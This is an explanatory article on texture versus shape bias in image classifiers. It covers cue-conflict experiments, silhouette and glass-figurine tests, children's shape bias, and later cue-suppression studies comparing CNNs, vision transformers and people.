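# Robustness of image classifiers to unusual textures and materials

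## What are shape, texture and material to an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that names what a photograph shows, choosing from a list of categories. It can misidentify an object whose print, coating or material is unusual for its kind, even when a person could easily recognize the object by its outline. Researchers usually call this weakness "texture bias", but they disagree about how large it is and whether the name fits.

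In a well-known early example, Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, gave a photograph of such a sofa to CaffeNet, a freely available classifier of the time. CaffeNet returned class 290, which is the jaguar in the standard numbering (Hugging Face, *Dataset Card for ImageNet*). The same list includes "studio couch, day bed" (class 831), so a correct answer was available. Khurshudov also tried services from Wolfram, Microsoft and Google, and reported that none of the classifiers identified the sofa correctly once he turned the picture by 90 degrees. As he admitted, the turn was a bit of a cheat, because it made the sofa's orientation unusual as well as its pattern. One picture can't show how common such errors are, but it raises the question of what the network was using to tell a jaguar from a couch.

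### From pixels to a name

To a program, a colour photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A common input size is 224 × 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. The classifier passes them through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score $z_c$ for each category $c$. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

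Suppose there are only three categories, and sofa, jaguar and armchair get scores of 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. They always add up to 100% over the list, so the program cannot answer "none of these". Khurshudov complained that a classifier puts every image into the closest category, however poor the likeness.

The list of categories comes from ImageNet. Its makers collected photographs from Flickr and search engines, and had people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk check that each one showed the intended category. The version in general use has 1,000 categories, 1,281,167 training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, and researchers normally report accuracy on the validation set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) a little at a time so that the correct label gets a higher probability.

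Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the classifier ranks the correct label first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the five ranked most probable. In sample outputs from the University of Tokyo, the guesses for a photograph of a leopard were jaguar, leopard and cheetah, in that order, which counts as wrong under top-1 but correct under top-5. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, reaches 76.1% top-1 and 92.9% top-5 accuracy in the tests reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

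### Three kinds of network

CaffeNet and ResNet-50 are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN uses small filters, which are grids of weights, often 3 × 3. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the nine values under the filter by the nine weights, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the weights are −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, the result is large where the image goes from dark to bright from left to right and zero on a patch of uniform brightness, so the filter detects one kind of vertical edge. Sliding the filter over the whole image, which is called convolution, produces a feature map, a grid showing how strongly the pattern is present at each place. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2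 block.

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the image that can affect its output, and it grows with depth. In VGG-19, a CNN with sixteen layers of 3 × 3 filters and five pooling layers, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 × 3 pixels and a unit in the second on 5 × 5. The receptive field is 124 pixels wide at the fourth pooling layer and 268 at the fifth, which is wider than the whole 224-pixel image. So the design allows a deep CNN to combine information across an entire object, but only experiments can show whether training leads it to do so.

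A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for a 224-pixel image. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. In every layer, an operation called self-attention then updates each patch's numbers using a weighted average over all the patches, with weights computed from the patches themselves. Information from one arm of the sofa can therefore reach the other arm in the first layer, whereas a CNN would need many layers. This makes it easier for a ViT to compare distant parts of an image, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so.

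A CNN or a ViT can end in a fixed list of scores, but CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, lets the user choose the classes. It has an image encoder (a CNN or a ViT) and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. Training uses photographs with captions, and moves each photograph's vector towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a sofa" and "a photo of a jaguar". The program takes the cosine of the angle between the image vector and each text vector, multiplies it by a scale factor and applies softmax to the results. With cosines of 0.28 and 0.25 and a factor of 100, the scores are 28 and 25 and the probabilities are about 95% and 5%, so a small difference in angle can produce a confident answer. The user can also add "a photo of a leopard-print sofa" to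 the candidates, which isn't possible with a standard ImageNet classifier.

### Texture as a statistic

In vision research, texture has a statistical meaning, unlike its everyday meaning of how a surface feels. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that measurements such as average brightness or the density of edges are roughly the same in every part of it. Fur and gravel are textures by this definition, and so is a photograph packed with bottles. A single bottle is not, because its neck differs from its base.

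If the statistics are the same everywhere, a description of the texture can leave out where things are. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, built such a description from the feature maps of VGG-19. Let $F_{ik}$ be the output of filter $i$ at position $k$ in some layer. The Gram matrix of that layer has the entries

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

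Each entry multiplies two feature maps position by position and adds up the products. Take a layer with just two filters and four positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 (dark spots) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Filter 2 (pale rings) | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Then $G_{11} = 1 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 5$, $G_{22} = 0 + 9 + 1 + 0 = 10$ and $G_{12} = 0 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 2$. Shuffling the columns into the order 3, 1, 4, 2 changes the rows to (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 3), but the sums contain the same terms, so the results are still 5, 10 and 2. $G$ therefore doesn't depend on where features occur, only on their strengths and which ones occur together. If the first row keeps its original order and only the second changes, to (0, 0, 3, 1), then $G_{12}$ rises from 2 to 6, because strong spots and strong rings now occur at the same position.

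To test how much of a texture Gram matrices capture, Gatys and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its Gram matrices matched those of a source image. Matching only the first layer produced little better than noise, but matching all the layers up to the fourth pooling layer produced images almost indistinguishable from many natural textures. The method did worse on very regular man-made patterns such as brick walls, and it failed altogether when the network had random weights. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) applies the method with small changes and also describes images that keep the look of the texture but lose its spatial layout.

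### Global shape, local shape and material

Gatys and colleagues also ran their method on an ordinary ImageNet photograph, which isn't a texture. The output kept small regions of the photograph intact but scrambled their arrangement, and the intact regions grew larger when the method matched more layers. The output therefore preserved local shape, the form of a small piece of an object, such as an eye or a handle, but lost global shape. Global shape is the overall arrangement of an object's contours and parts. It includes both the silhouette and the contours inside it, such as the line where a sofa's seat meets its back.

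The border between local shape and texture depends on scale. Each rosette on a jaguar's coat has a shape, and a few hundred of them make a texture. A Gram matrix from a deep layer captures the shape of the rosettes as well as the texture of the coat. So when a paper reports that a network relies on "texture", what that means depends on the size of the image pieces the test left intact.

Material is the substance of a surface, as far as an image reveals it. A surface's colour comes from its reflectance, the share of light of each colour that it sends back. Its gloss depends on how much of that light leaves in a mirror-like direction instead of scattering. A transparent surface lets through light from behind it, often bending it. Fine relief, such as the nap of velvet, casts tiny shadows that change with the lighting. Different materials can have nearly the same texture, as when the same leopard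 print appears on cotton, vinyl and real fur.

Statistics like the Gram matrix carry information about material. Gatys and colleagues cite work by Cimpoi and others, who recognised materials well from a similar summary of CNN features that ignores position. But the definition of texture fits some materials badly. The highlights on a chrome kettle are distorted reflections of the kitchen, and the pixels inside a clean wine glass mostly show the tablecloth. Neither pattern has stationary statistics, and both change when the object moves to another room.

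### Why texture is usually a good cue

A cue is any property of an image that carries information about the object's class. Texture is a strong cue in ordinary photographs. Khurshudov explained why, using big cats as an example. A leopard's silhouette can vary from a full body with four paws to just a back and a curled tail, but its spots are visible in nearly all photographs. The spots also distinguish species with similar bodies: jaguars have large rosettes with a dark spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots.

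Such distinctions help a classifier on ImageNet. Of its 1,000 categories, the first 398 are animals, including 118 breeds of dog. For a few of the others, such as velvet, wool and thatch, the correct answer is practically the surface itself. When Geirhos and colleagues showed a ResNet-50 a patch of elephant skin with no elephant around it, the network gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 81.4%, though they had chosen only texture images that their networks classified correctly.

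Two further studies measured how well images can be classified by texture. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds its inputs, on Gram matrices from the last pooling layer of VGG-19. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because units that deep can depend on the whole image, so their features may include some global shape. Brendel and Bethge avoided this problem with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit depends on more than a small square of pixels. A square 9 pixels wide can contain a bit of fur or the corner of an eye, but not a whole dog. Geirhos and colleagues report that BagNets reach a top-5 accuracy on ImageNet of 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide, 80.3% with 17 and 70.0% with 9, against 92.9% for the ordinary ResNet-50. Guessing would score 0.5%.

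Khurshudov's guess about the sofa follows the same logic. If a collection holds 99 leopards and one leopard-print sofa, a rule that always answers "leopard" is wrong only 1% of the time, so training does little to replace it. The rule fails when such sofas become common, which is a case of distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test images. His conclusion that CNNs ignore spatial structure altogether went too far, because their receptive fields allow them to use it. Researchers have since tested the point with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

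### What children do

People, by contrast, tend to go by shape when they learn what things are called. According to a grant summary on Grantome, Landau, Smith and Jones published the founding experiment in 1988, with two- and three-year-olds and adults. The experimenter shows a made-up object, calls it something like "a dax", and asks which other objects are a dax. Some of these match the first in shape, others in material or size. By the age of about two, children systematically choose the one with the same shape.

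Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, review the thirty years of work that followed. They concede that the first study was too small by today's standards, but find the effect robust. A child's vocabulary predicts the preference for shape better than age does, and teaching toddlers to attend to shape early speeds up their learning of nouns outside the laboratory. Around their first birthday, children recognise things largely by local shape, that is, by telltale parts such as duck bills, cat whiskers and car wheels. They come to rely on overall form later, closer to the age of two.

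Children can see texture, but they use it for words other than the names of objects. Soja, Carey and Spelke (1992), in *Perception, ontology, and word meaning*, summarise experiments in which three-year-olds applied a new noun for an object to things of the same shape, and a new adjective to things of the same colour or texture. When the thing named is a non-solid substance, English-speaking children also pay more attention to material if they hear "some dax" rather than "a dax".

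Comparing children's shape bias with that of classifiers requires some care. The test objects are usually simple, and the right choice is an exact copy in shape. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias* points out that the task therefore measures whether a child knows that shape matters for names, and demands little skill in analysing complicated forms. The task also tests a first guess about an unfamiliar category, whereas ImageNet classifiers have been trained on an average of over a thousand examples per category. Kucker and colleagues stress that people also know much more about familiar things than their shape. Even among new objects, animals are an exception to the shape bias. When the made-up object had eyes or other signs of life, English-speaking three-year-olds no longer went by shape alone, and extended the name only to things that matched in several properties,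 including texture.

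## Which does a classifier follow when shape and texture disagree?

An ordinary photograph of a leopard shows both its outline and its spots, so a correct answer doesn't reveal which one the classifier used. Cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin, separate the two cues. Geirhos and colleagues ran the best-known test with such images (ICLR 2019). When an answer matched either cue, people nearly always named the shape, while the four CNNs tested more often named the texture.

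### How to put elephant skin on a cat

The test used 16 everyday categories: five animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six other objects (chair, oven, knife, bottle, clock and keyboard). Geirhos and colleagues collected 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten per category, and 48 photographs of textures, three per category. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. Many man-made objects have no typical surface, so for those they used pictures crowded with copies of the object. They replaced any picture that any of the four networks misclassified, so a network's error on a combined image couldn't come from failing to recognise the original object or texture.

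To combine the pictures they used style transfer, which Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016 as an extension of their texture synthesis. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image to lower the following sum (leaving out constants):

$$L = \alpha \sum_{i,k} (F_{ik} - P_{ik})^2 + \beta \sum_{i,j} (G_{ij} - A_{ij})^2$$

$F$ holds the feature maps of the new image in a deep layer of a CNN, and $P$ holds those of the object photograph. $G$ and $A$ are the Gram matrices of the new image and the texture photograph, and the program adds up their differences over several layers. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the two aims. The $\alpha$ term compares feature maps position by position, which keeps the cat's ears and back where they were. The $\beta$ term ignores position, so the elephant's wrinkles can go anywhere. In the earlier example with two filters and four positions,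 shuffling the columns raises the $\alpha$ sum from 0 to 26 but leaves the $\beta$ sum at 0.

Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations of the 160 objects and 48 textures, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded from the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture, leaving 1,200 in which the two conflicted. One of the images they printed has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 gave the original cat photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. For the combined image, its top three answers were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri, a kind of lemur (26.4%), and black swan (9.6%), which left about 0.1% for the other 997 classes, including cats.

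### The same test for people and networks

Each of ten people viewed all 1,280 images in about 47 minutes, sitting in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest. Each trial began with a small square shown for 300 milliseconds. The image then appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the paper's main text, or 200 according to its appendix, which fits the 47-minute total better. A patch of noise followed for 200 milliseconds. The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison fairer to CNNs because they process an image in a single pass. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Participants were told to click on the category they saw and that there was "no right or wrong answer".

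The networks received the same images. Geirhos and colleagues grouped the networks' answers from 1,000 ImageNet classes into 16 categories using WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

Other groups of people, and the same four networks, also classified images without a conflict. People and networks got almost all the object photographs right, whether in colour or in greyscale, and almost all the textures. For the networks this is no surprise in the case of the colour photographs and the textures, since the selection had removed their errors. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the objects with black silhouettes, the networks did much worse than people, and on drawings made only of edges the gap was wider still. That fits a reliance on texture, but there is another explanation. CNNs tend to do badly on any kind of image that was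 missing from their training, and a black shape on white differs from a photograph in more than its lack of texture. The cue-conflict images look more like photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues gave them the most weight:

| | Year of release | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 17.2% | 82.8% |
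| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 22.1% | 77.9% |

These are shares of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. All the networks in this section date from 2012 to 2018, so the scores of later models need separate treatment.

To check whether people had misunderstood what they were supposed to name, Geirhos and colleagues showed the same images to two more groups of ten people. One group was told to ignore the texture and name the shape, and its results were almost identical to those under neutral instructions. The other group was told to ignore the shape and name the texture, but still leaned substantially towards shape. Its members were also slower, with a median response time of 942 milliseconds against 828. So people seem to find it very hard to ignore shape even when they try.

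The networks' preference also appeared in other designs, including the much deeper ResNet-152 and the very compact SqueezeNet. A ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different photograph collection, behaved similarly, so the preference wasn't specific to ImageNet.

Style transfer builds its textures out of CNN features, which might make them especially easy for CNNs to recognise. In a further experiment with 32 people, Geirhos and colleagues avoided style transfer by cutting object silhouettes out of texture photographs. People again favoured shape. The networks preferred texture less strongly than with the style-transfer images, but Geirhos and colleagues found the silhouettes harder to interpret because they separate shape from texture less clearly. The whole study, including this experiment, had 97 observers and 48,560 trials. Critics have since raised other objections to the style-transfer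 images. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that their "texture" also carries colour and local shape.

### The shape-bias score

The shape column of the table gives what researchers now call the shape bias. If $N_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $N_t$ the number that match the texture, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_s}{N_s + N_t}$$

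and the texture bias is one minus this. Suppose a network sees 100 cue-conflict images and gives the shape answer for 20, the texture answer for 60 and some other answer for the remaining 20. Its shape bias is 20 / (20 + 60) = 25%, and its texture bias is 75%. The other 20 answers, such as "clock" for a cat with elephant skin, have no effect on the score.

This makes the score easy to misread. A network with 2 shape answers, 6 texture answers and 92 others would also have a shape bias of 25%, although it recognised almost nothing. A program that guesses at random among the 16 categories will match the shape in one case out of 16 and the texture equally often, so its shape bias will be 50%. A network that recognised both cues in every image and chose between them by tossing a coin would also score 50%.

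Answers that matched neither shape nor texture were common. Geirhos and colleagues noted that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks, because the program had paired objects and textures at random. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports shape and texture matches separately, as shares of all images. Its baseline network named the shape in 14.4% of cases and the texture in 47.7%, for a shape bias of 23.2%. The remaining 37.9% of answers matched neither.

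The separate figures can also change what a difference in shape bias seems to mean. The same paper tested several CORNets, which are networks built to resemble the visual system of primates:

| | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORNet-S | 13.3% | 51.9% | 34.8% | 20.3% |
| CORNet-R | 19.6% | 33.8% | 46.6% | 36.7% |

CORNet-R's shape bias is almost twice as high as CORNet-S's, but it identified the shape only 6.3 percentage points more often. It identified the texture 18.1 points less often, which accounts for most of the difference in shape bias. Someone who saw only the shape bias would probably think CORNet-R is much better at recognizing shapes than it is.

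### Silhouettes, glass figurines and outlines

A few months before the ICLR conference, the psychologists Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) published a different set of tests in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They tested AlexNet and VGG-19, with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers. In each experiment with 20 or 40 images, half the images showed animals and half showed man-made objects. The table gives the number of images that the networks classified correctly by shape.

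| Images | Number | VGG-19, first choice | VGG-19, top five | AlexNet, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes filled with another object's texture | 40 | 5 | 8 | not tested |
| Glass figurines | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Outlines | 40 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Plain black silhouettes | 40 | 12 | 20 | 15 |

The filled silhouettes included a teapot with the surface of a golf ball and a camel with the stripes of a zebra. VGG-19's first choice matched the shape for 5 of the 40 images and the texture for 4. By the formula above, that is a shape bias of 56%, far higher than the 17.2% that Geirhos and colleagues found for the closely related VGG-16. But the 56% is based on only nine images, because the first choice for the other 31 matched neither cue. For an airplane covered in otter fur, for instance, the model's top three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook". When Baker and colleagues instead compared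 the probabilities of the two labels for each image, the texture label was more probable for 23 images and the shape label for 17.

Shape and texture did about equally well in this experiment, and usually the network followed neither. A later paper from the same research, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the experiment as showing that networks simply go by texture, but the original numbers don't support that. The shape label beat the texture label for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. Baker and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this difference. One, which matches Khurshudov's point about leopards, is that an animal's outline varies a lot from picture to picture. Another is that sofas and many other man-made objects come in many materials, so training may teach a network to discount texture for them.

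The glass figurine images were photographs of real ornaments, nearly all on plain backgrounds. Neither network's first choice was correct for any of the 20. VGG-19 labelled a goose a "web site", a polar bear a "can opener" and a fox a "chain", and it often suggested glass or metal kitchenware. The correct label was in the top five only for a shark and a grand piano. Baker and colleagues then tried five more glass pianos, and VGG-19 missed them all. On average the correct label ranked about 163rd out of 1,000, better than the roughly 500th expected from a random order, but the networks needn't have got this advantage from the shape of the particular figurine. When the labels of the ten animals were compared with each other, the correct one ranked no higher than chance would predict, and the same was true of the man-made objects.

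Outline drawings avoid the misleading surface cues of glass because the inside of the object looks just like the background. The networks still did no better on them, although people named all the drawings easily. VGG-19's top five answers included "envelope" for 19 of the 40 drawings, probably because training photographs of envelopes are also white with thin dark marks. They included "corkscrew" for 15. Some wrong answers, such as "safety pin", suggest that the network took the line itself for the object.

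VGG-19 did much better on plain black silhouettes, with the correct answer in its top five for 20 of the 40. The silhouettes were all equally black, so its answers could differ only because of their contours. Surface still mattered a great deal. When Baker and colleagues coloured the same silhouettes white on a black background, VGG-19's score fell to 7, and in red on white it was 9. It recognised a black cannon, but its top five for the red version included "fire engine" and not the correct answer.

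### Scrambled parts and jagged edges

To find out what kind of shape information VGG-19 had used, Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of six silhouettes that it had classified correctly (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin). In one version, they rearranged the parts, which destroyed the global shape but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they gave the outline a sawtooth edge, which disrupted the local contours but kept the global shape.

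VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for five of the six scrambled objects, and gave "sweatshirt" for the sixth, a shirt. It got none of the sawtooth versions right. By contrast, with one second to look, ten people named 23% of the scrambled objects, and ten others named 92% of the objects with sawtooth edges.

Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks use local shape, such as the claw of a hammer, but have no access to global shape. Their account also explains why the networks did better with man-made objects. A hammer can be identified by its claw alone, and a trombone by its long tubes, whereas telling one four-legged animal from another often depends on proportions.

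The experiment is good evidence that local shape can be enough, but weaker evidence that global shape has no effect. It used one network and six images, all of which the network already recognised. Scrambling did have some effect, since the correct label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The sawtooth edge may also have added a misleading cue as well as removing information. VGG-19's wrong answers included poodles and curly-coated retrievers, so the edge probably looked like curly fur.

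### Earlier evidence for shape

Before these papers, some researchers had concluded nearly the opposite. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, showed VGG-19, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet drawings of 61 common objects in colour, in greyscale and as black silhouettes. The networks named 80–90% of the colour drawings correctly. Accuracy fell by about 15 points in greyscale and by another 30 for silhouettes, to roughly 40%. People, who saw each drawing for a tenth of a second, also found the silhouettes much harder, and the networks did about 20% worse than people. The networks chose only among the 61 correct names, an easier task than Baker and colleagues' networks faced, but random guessing would still have scored under 2%.

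Kubilius and colleagues also compared the CNNs' outputs for different shapes. They used nine invented objects that varied independently in proportions (tall, square or wide) and character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People had judged objects of the same character to be alike even when their proportions differed, and the CNNs' outputs grouped them the same way. Another test used simple solids, each with two altered versions. One version changed a property that is visible from almost any angle, such as whether the solid's axis is curved. The other changed a measurement, and its pixels differed from the original's by at least as much. People find the first kind of change more striking, and it also produced the larger difference in the CNNs' outputs more often than chance would predict.

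*Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) adapted a test that psychologists give to children using made-up objects. Each trial gives a network a probe object and two others, one matching it only in shape and one matching it only in colour. The shape bias here is the share of trials in which the network gives the probe the same label as the shape match, so 50% would mean no preference. Inception, a CNN from the same family as GoogLeNet, scored 68% on one set of images and 97% on another. Matching Networks, which learn a new class from a single example, scored 70% and 100%.

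In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, a summary for general readers, Barrett and Ritter (2017) reported that this preference grew during early training, as it does in children. It also varied between copies of the same network that started from different random weights, even when they were equally accurate. They described the result as a preference for shape over "colour or texture", but the competing object matched the probe in colour, so the experiment supports only the claim about colour. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) likewise suggests that the networks may have appeared to favour shape because colour was the only alternative.

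A preference for shape over colour isn't built into CNNs. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) tested them on negatives, which keep an object's shape but reverse its brightness and colours. Networks trained only on normal images did much worse on negatives, but those also trained on correctly labelled negatives did about equally well on both kinds of image. The paper then trained a network on handwritten digits with shifted labels for the negatives, so that a negative 3 counted as a 4. The network reached 99.5% accuracy on both the normal digits and the relabelled negatives, so it gave the same shape two different names depending on its brightness.

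### How both sets of results can be true

These findings seem to clash mainly because shape competed with a different cue in each test. In the test on made-up objects it competed with colour, which is a weak cue for these networks, since Geirhos and colleagues' four CNNs recognised greyscale photographs about as well as colour ones. In a black silhouette, very little competes with shape. In the cue-conflict images, shape competed with a texture that all four networks had already recognised on its own. So Inception can follow shape over colour in 97% of trials while its relative GoogLeNet follows shape over texture in only 31%.

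Baker and colleagues describe a related difficulty, which they call the "latency problem". A network may have learned something about shape that stays hidden while a stronger cue is available, so a texture-based answer to a cue-conflict image doesn't show that the network has learned nothing about shape. Silhouettes can reveal what it has learned, and the two groups that used them got fairly similar results. VGG-19 had the correct answer in its top five for half of Baker and colleagues' silhouettes, and Kubilius and colleagues' networks named about 40% of theirs. The groups differ mainly in how they judge such scores. Kubilius and colleagues emphasise that they are far above chance, while Baker and colleagues give more weight to the fact that they are well below human performance.

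These papers also use "shape" to mean different things. Spikes and smooth bulges are local features, while being tall or wide is a global one. The networks tested by Kubilius and colleagues grouped invented objects by spikiness rather than proportions, which is what Baker and colleagues would later predict for a system that relies on local shape. But people grouped the objects the same way, so this test can't distinguish a human-like sense of shape from a purely local one.

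The remaining disagreement is about whether CNNs can learn to classify by global shape alone. Baker and colleagues suspected that they couldn't, even with training designed for that purpose, but left the question to future experiments. Geirhos and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22% to 81% when they retrained it on Stylized-ImageNet, in which texture no longer predicts the class. This doesn't prove that the network uses global shape, because a network could also choose the shape category on cue-conflict images by recognising local pieces of contour, such as a cat's ear, without registering how they fit together.

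## Does the texture-bias finding survive stricter tests?

Geirhos and colleagues' result depends on how they made their images and how they counted the answers. Since 2022, four other groups have changed one or both. Two concluded that networks rely more on shape than texture. A third found that a standard ResNet-50 recognises the two cues about equally well, and the fourth found that texture matters more to CNNs than shape does. The four groups didn't all ask the same question, so some of their conclusions are compatible.

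### Texture that stops at the object's edge

Style transfer spreads the borrowed texture, such as an elephant's wrinkles, over the whole image, including the background. In the tests that psychologists give to children, the texture stops at the edge of the object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake thought the extra texture might explain the networks' texture bias, so in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* they covered the background with a white mask at six levels of opacity. The levels ranged from fully transparent, which left the original cue-conflict image unchanged, to fully opaque, which left the textured object on plain white.

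Tartaglini and colleagues also replaced the naming task with a version of the "dax" test. Each trial used three images: an anchor, one with the anchor's shape but another texture, and one with the anchor's texture but another shape. The network turned each image into a list of numbers, taken from the layer just before the class scores. The researchers then computed the cosine similarity between the anchor's list and each of the other two. The trial counted as a choice of shape if the shape match had the higher similarity, and of texture if the texture match did. Every trial produces a choice, so choosing shape in 50% of trials would again mean no preference.

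An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape in only 2% of trials with the original backgrounds, but in slightly more than half on plain white. Also on white, a ViT, CLIP, and a CNN trained on video from a camera on one child's head each chose the shape in 70–80% of trials. A ResNet-50 trained on unlabeled images with a method called DINO did so in nearly all of them.

Part of this shift may come from the design of the trials. The two images with the same shape had the same silhouette in the same position, so on a white background many of their pixels matched. Even untrained ResNet-50s with random weights strongly preferred shape. But two checks make the result more convincing. Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions and shrank them to as little as a fifth of their size, and all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. They also had the label-trained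 networks name the masked images, as in the original experiment, and found a very similar pattern.

The preference for shape was weaker with unfamiliar objects, which are closer to what children see in these tests. Tartaglini and colleagues filled 16 simple shapes with 16 textures to make 256 objects. Each object has 15 possible shape matches and 15 possible texture matches, which gives 57,600 trials. Most networks chose shape less often as the objects got bigger, and some preferred texture at the largest sizes, perhaps because a bigger object shows more of its texture. But the trained ResNet-50, ViT and CLIP all chose shape more often than untrained copies did, so training had pushed them towards shape.

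The white mask both removes texture from the background and gives the object a crisp outline. The experiment therefore shows that ResNet-50's preference depends on how much of each cue the image contains, not that the network prefers shape in general. Geirhos and colleagues had also confined texture to the object when they cut silhouettes out of texture photographs, and their networks still leaned towards texture. Tartaglini and colleagues point to a difference inside the outline. A cut-out of a cat erases its eyes and legs and may bring in recognisable parts of something else, whereas a masked style-transfer image keeps the cat's inner contours.

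### What was wrong with the images?

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues went further in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (NeurIPS 2025), raising three objections to the original experiment.

One objection is that the "texture" in a cue-conflict image also contains colour and local shape. For instance, pieces of chair are visible in an image that combines a boat with a chair texture. The objection is stronger for man-made objects, whose "textures" were crowds of copies of the object, than for animals, whose textures were mostly skin or fur.

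Another objection is that the texture fills the background as well as the object. A CNN adds up evidence from the whole image, so the texture class has an advantage because it covers more area. Tartaglini and colleagues' results support this, since removing the background alone raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 2% to just over 50%.

The third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Geirhos and colleagues' control group had to name the texture and still leaned towards shape, but this doesn't answer the objection because its members clicked on the same icons. However, the icons can't explain why the networks named the texture, since they could only affect the human answers.

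Burgert and colleagues' more basic objection is that cue-conflict images measure preference, meaning which cue a classifier follows when two cues disagree. In an ordinary photograph the cues agree, and the practical question is how much the classifier's accuracy depends on each one, which they call reliance. A network might follow a cue in a conflict because the cue is conspicuous, even if the network could classify ordinary images without it.

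### Weakening one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue in ordinary photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained, a method called cue suppression. They used four main alterations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. In a 224-pixel image each piece is about 75 pixels wide, which is large enough to hold a dog's whole head.
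- To disrupt local shape, they shuffled a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. An eye or an ear may survive, but many parts end up cut in two.
- To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, in which neighbours of a similar colour count for more. Fur becomes smooth, while the strong edge between a dark dog and pale grass stays fairly sharp.
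- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

The test used 800 photographs, 50 in each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each photograph once, either in its original form or in one of the four altered versions, for 200 milliseconds. They answered by clicking a word, instead of an icon, in an alphabetical grid, and could also choose "not clear". A network was counted as correct if it gave the right category a probability above 50%.

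The table shows retained accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ResNet-50 appears twice, once with basic training and once with a modern training recipe. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, MobileNetV3 is a small CNN for phones, and DeiT is a ViT trained on ImageNet.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
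| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
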